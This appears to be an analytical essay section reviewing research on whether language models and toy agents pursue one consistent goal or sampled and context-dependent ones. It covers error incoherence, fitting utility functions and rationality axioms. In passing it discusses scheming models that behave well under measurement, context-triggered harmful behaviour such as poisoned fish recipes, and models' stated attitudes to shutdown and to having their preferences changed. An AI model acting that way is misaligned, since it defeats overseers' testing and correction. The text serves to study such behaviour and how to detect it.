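A single episode shows only whether the agent wavers, so it can't distinguish an agent that draws a goal for each episode from one that has only ever had one goal. Repeating the level does distinguish them, but averaging, voting, a single goal fixed in training and switching goals according to a lamp all look the same if the lamp doesn't change.

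Thirty runs are more than enough to detect an agent that samples one of two goals with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because the chance that it takes the same route in every run is less than one in a million. But a goal with a weight of 0.01 has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the thirty runs.

Experimenters can detect that a model's goal depends on a feature of the context only if they think to vary that feature. Models that learned to poison fish recipes, for example, gave no harmful answers to questions about road trips, so a test that asked only about road trips would have missed the behavior.

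Opening the slow route distinguishes the averaging agent only if the route is worth more than 0.6. An agent that plans for the worst case or minimizes its largest regret would take the route at any payoff above 0, so an experimenter should try several payoffs.

A voting agent and a network whose only goal is the coin behave identically in all four tests. Telling them apart would require repeating the training to see whether some runs produce a network that goes for the exit. The tests also do not distinguish an averaging agent from one that is certain it values both objects.

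### Error incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks many times. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. To measure this, they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is the total variance across a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

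An agent that draws a new goal in each episode might take the coin route 60% of the time and the exit route 40% of the time. If the coin route is written as (1, 0) and the exit route as (0, 1), the agent's average answer is (0.6, 0.4). If the developers intended the agent to pursue the coin, the squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The average squared distance from the correct answer is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which leaves 0.48 for the variance. The error incoherence is the variance's share of that average squared distance, 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. If the developers had intended the exit, the same agent would have an error incoherence of 0.4, so the measure depends on the intended goal as well as on the agent. A network that always takes the wrong route has an error incoherence of 0, as does an averaging agent that always takes the slow route when only the coin counts as correct.

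Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that have since been superseded. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software problems from GitHub (SWE-bench), and questions about an AI's attitude to matters such as its own survival. They collected at least 30 answers per question. In the main analysis they measured distance with a formula based on probabilities, but squared differences gave qualitatively the same results.

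| What changed | Effect on error incoherence |
|---|---|
| Questions on which models reasoned or acted for longer | Rose in every task |
| Longer attempts compared with shorter attempts at the same question | Substantially higher, with similar accuracy |
| A larger reasoning budget, set by the user | Fell slightly, except for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Larger Qwen3 models, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 models, hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |
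| Larger models trained to imitate an optimizer | Rose |
| Averaging several answers from o4-mini | Fell |

In the optimizer test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to copy a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks did better overall, but bias shrank much faster with size than variance did. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. They also report a survey in which people judged more intelligent entities, including animals, organizations and AI models, to be less coherent.

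When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias didn't change. Averaging 32 runs of the coin agent would likewise cut its variance from 0.48 to 0.015 but leave its squared bias at 0.32. Averaging therefore makes the system more consistent without bringing its goal closer to the intended one. It is also hard to average in tasks where an action can't be undone.

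Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

### What critics dispute

Critics first objected to the measure's name, which was originally just "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of 0.999, even though it would rarely be wrong. A broken program that always gives the same answer would score 0. An agent that randomizes because a game rewards unpredictability could score high while playing perfectly.

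Members of Hägele's team accepted that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications for alignment. The revised version uses "error incoherence" and explains that the measure describes what errors look like, not how frequent they are. But they defended the measure's relevance, arguing that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goals it pursues will differ between copies and over time, whereas scheming toward a fixed goal would show up as bias.

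This defense works for a scheming model only if its errors show up during the test, and a model that behaved well while researchers were measuring it could make few errors of any kind. Separately, the coin agent has an error incoherence of 0.6, yet in 40% of its episodes it goes straight to the exit, as competently as a network whose only goal is the exit. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe if pursuing a wrong goal for one episode is dangerous.

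Another objection is that the experiments don't show why longer reasoning is correlated with more variable errors. Models reason longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question removes that difference in difficulty, but another explanation remains. A question may have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long argument can support. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, not because long reasoning makes a model erratic. The correlation is well supported, but researchers would have to rule out this explanation before concluding that length itself causes the variation.

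The critics also thought the summary of the results on model size was selective, since error incoherence stayed level or fell in most of the comparisons. The reply was that incoherence rose in two of the three main settings and the results were mixed in the third, so greater intelligence does not reliably reduce it. This is fair, but the two settings where it rose were the survey and the optimizer test, and the evidence for actual language models is mixed.

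### Mistakes, sampled goals and context

Suppose three agents each go to the coin in 60% of recorded runs. The first picks a goal at random at the start of each run. The second wants only the coin but takes a wrong turn 40% of the time. The third goes to the coin only when the lamp is lit. The lamp was lit in 60% of the runs, but its state was not recorded. If going to the coin counts as correct, all three agents have an error incoherence of 0.6.

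Testers can identify the agent that switches goals by context if they record the context. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hägele and colleagues asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers for each set. Their variance includes both differences caused by the examples and differences between answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers within a set with answers across sets would separate the two. All of the variance would be between contexts for the lamp agent and within them for the agent that draws a goal in each run.

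To distinguish an agent that draws one goal at the start of a run from one that makes mistakes, the experimenter can put several choices in the run. If there are five forks, each with one path toward the coin and one toward the exit, the agent that drew its goal at the start takes the path toward the same target at all five. An agent that errs independently at each fork does so in only 9% of runs. An agent that draws a new goal at every fork would do so equally often, but it should never enter a dead end that is worthless under both goals, while an agent that makes mistakes sometimes will. Giving the agent more time should also reduce mistakes without changing the weights of its goals. Neither check is conclusive, since mistakes can be systematic.

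Most of the tasks in the study reveal little about mixed goals. A wrong answer to a chemistry question rarely serves a goal, so the variation there is probably due to mistakes. The questions about survival and shutdown are more relevant. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. For open-ended versions of such questions, Hägele and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and found that the answers varied more when the models reasoned longer. A model that picked an attitude to shutdown at random in each run would produce this pattern, but so would a model that had no settled attitude and improvised.

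### Fitting one utility function to a model's choices

Other researchers have looked for choice incoherence directly, by asking models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two of these at a time, in both orders, and required the answer "A" or "B". Because answers to the same question varied, they fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

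P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and both have a variance of 1, the model chooses the one with the higher average 76% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. For the largest models, preferences among three outcomes had a less than 1% chance of forming a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also assigned gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes. In free-form answers, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

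A single utility function can fit a model's answers well even if the model has more than one goal. Suppose a model answers each question by picking the coin goal with probability 0.6 or the exit goal with probability 0.4. When the goals disagree, it gives the coin goal's answer more often. The coin goal's utility function therefore predicts the majority answer to every question, although the exit goal determines 40% of the answers.

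The rate of cycles is more informative. This model prefers the coin route to the slow route, the slow route to the exit route, and the coin route to the exit route, each in 60% of answers. If it drew a goal afresh for each question, the probability of a cycle would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, nearly the same as for random answers. A rate below 1% is therefore evidence against a fresh draw for each question, at least between goals that disagree about many outcomes. It is not evidence against averaging or a single goal drawn in training, because neither produces cycles. Context switching is also hard to detect this way, because the researchers asked every question in the same format.

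When the format changed from forced choices to free-form answers, up to 40% of the answers did not match the utilities fitted to the forced choices. The model's goals may have depended on the format, but errors in the fitted utilities could also explain the mismatch.

GPT-4o's choices about delayed money fit a mixture of goals unusually well. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of the later amount falls by a smaller percentage each month, rather than an exponential one, in which the percentage stays the same. An agent that averages goals with different discount rates also discounts by a smaller percentage each month. If one goal discounts by 1% a month and another by 20%, and both have equal weight, the average falls 10.5% in the first month but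 only about 1% a month after five years, when the impatient goal adds almost nothing to it. But humans also discount hyperbolically, and a model could have picked up the pattern from their writing.

Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed. This resembles the behavior of the agent that gives something up to stop the lamp from changing, but the models were only stating preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models would resist a change.

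Researchers disagree about how strong the trend toward coherence is. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) that still found substantial incoherence.

### The axioms and longer reasoning

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and measured the share of a model's decisions that satisfied them. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher than models that didn't. The researchers concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, and that estimating utilities for them makes little sense.

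They then studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. It accepted a gamble almost exactly when the expected payoff was higher than the guaranteed amount. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. An expected-utility maximizer that estimated the unknown odds at 50% would not have this preference.

This result is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more variable errors, because the two studies compare different things. Tak and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found the strongest effect when a model happened to reason longer than usual. When users deliberately allowed more reasoning, error incoherence generally fell a little. Reasoning can therefore improve a model's choices overall even if unusually long reasoning is a sign of more variable errors.

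Later work on more models supports the benefit of reasoning. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 leading and open models on risky choices. Reasoning models behaved close to rationally, and were little affected by the order of the options or by whether they were described as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational and were affected by both. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues in which even models with extended reasoning gave substantially inconsistent probabilities for logically related events.

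These results show how well a model calculates, but not how many goals it has. A network that pursues the wrong goal with perfect consistency satisfies all the axioms. Tak and colleagues also tested models on their single most probable output, which hides any variation that sampling a goal would cause.

Their tests with emotions come closer to context switching. Qwen3 stopped gambling altogether when prompted to act mildly afraid, and gambled even at unfavorable odds when prompted to be angry. Yet its score on the axioms fell only modestly. A model can therefore be fairly consistent within each context while its preferences differ sharply between them. But the prompts asked for these changes, so the result doesn't show that training left the model with several goals.

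The models' written reasoning also raises doubts about what such tests measure. When offered a choice between $20 and $30, a Qwen3 model reasoned at length about whether the user was testing it, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

### What a consistency test can miss

Andrews proposes a more complete way to test consistency but runs no new experiments. He uses theorems that give the exact conditions under which a finite set of answers could come from some rational agent. One theorem applies when a model splits a budget between goods at various prices. The model's choices fit some utility function if and only if they never contradict each other, directly or through a chain of comparisons.

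An agent might want only item X when a lamp is lit and only item Y when it is off. X costs 2 and Y costs 1 when the lamp is lit, and the prices are reversed when it is off. If the agent has 10 to spend each time, it buys five X with the lamp lit and five Y with it off, although five of the other item would have cost half as much. Each purchase implies that the agent prefers what it bought, so the two purchases contradict each other.

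A common index of consistency measures how far the budgets would have to shrink before such contradictions disappear. It is 1 for perfectly consistent choices and 0.5 here. An agent that averaged the two goals would score 1. An agent that drew the X goal for one purchase and the Y goal for the other would score 0.5, the same as the lamp agent, so a low score doesn't identify the cause.

Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, since a grocery shopper and an investor need not have the same preferences. This is sensible for his purpose, but it would hide context switching. The lamp agent scores 1 if it is tested only in the light or only in the dark, so detecting a gate requires comparing batches from different contexts.

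Existing results suggest the comparison would matter. According to Andrews, a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on this index in four domains, higher than human subjects did, though the tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. A 2025 study by Wen found that assigning models an expert role, such as economist, substantially lowered their consistency.

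Another test bears on whether a model's uncertainty guides its choices, as averaging requires. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) has a model estimate the probability that a patient has a condition and make a decision about the diagnosis, then checks whether any rational agent could hold those beliefs and make those decisions. Andrews reports that the models' stated beliefs did not fully explain their choices. If the same is true of beliefs about goals, a model that says it is 60% sure of one goal may not give that goal a weight of 0.6 when it acts. Andrews also notes that nobody appears to have applied the strictest test of this kind, which checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can jointly explain a model's investment choices.

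### Adding an option

The slow route is the clearest test of averaging, but few experiments with language models resemble it. The closest ones test independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an option should not change how an agent chooses between the options it already had. An averaging agent with fixed weights meets this requirement. It takes the slow route when that becomes available, but it still ranks the coin above the exit. An agent that rescales each goal to the available options violates the requirement, as the pit example showed. A voting agent can also violate it if its votes split between two paths to the coin.

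*Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tested four small open models on film recommendations. The models violated this requirement in 30–59% of cases, but transitivity in only 5–13%. At first glance, these rates fit agents that rescale or vote better than they fit agents that average. But the length and order of a list also easily sway small models, and the choices did not involve goals that training had left undecided.

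When a model's answers vary, the requirement applies to the ratio between the probabilities of two options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines such an axiom for the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible answer, and it groups answers that stand for the same option. A sampler passes when the slow route opens, because its ratio of coin to exit stays at 0.6 to 0.4. If a second, equally good path to the coin opens instead, the sampler may split its coin choices evenly between the two paths, and the ratio of the original path to the exit falls to 0.3 to 0.4. If the two paths were not grouped, the sampler would seem to have changed its preferences.

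The ship dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues could directly test how a model combines goals. Their model learned both to follow a charter and to seek profit, and they varied the price of following the charter. They could add a ship that comes a close second under both motives. A model that weighs the motives against each other should often choose that ship, while a model that acts on one motive per case, either drawn at random or picked by a cue, should almost never choose it. Repeating each case and varying the wording would then help to tell whether the model draws at random or follows a cue.
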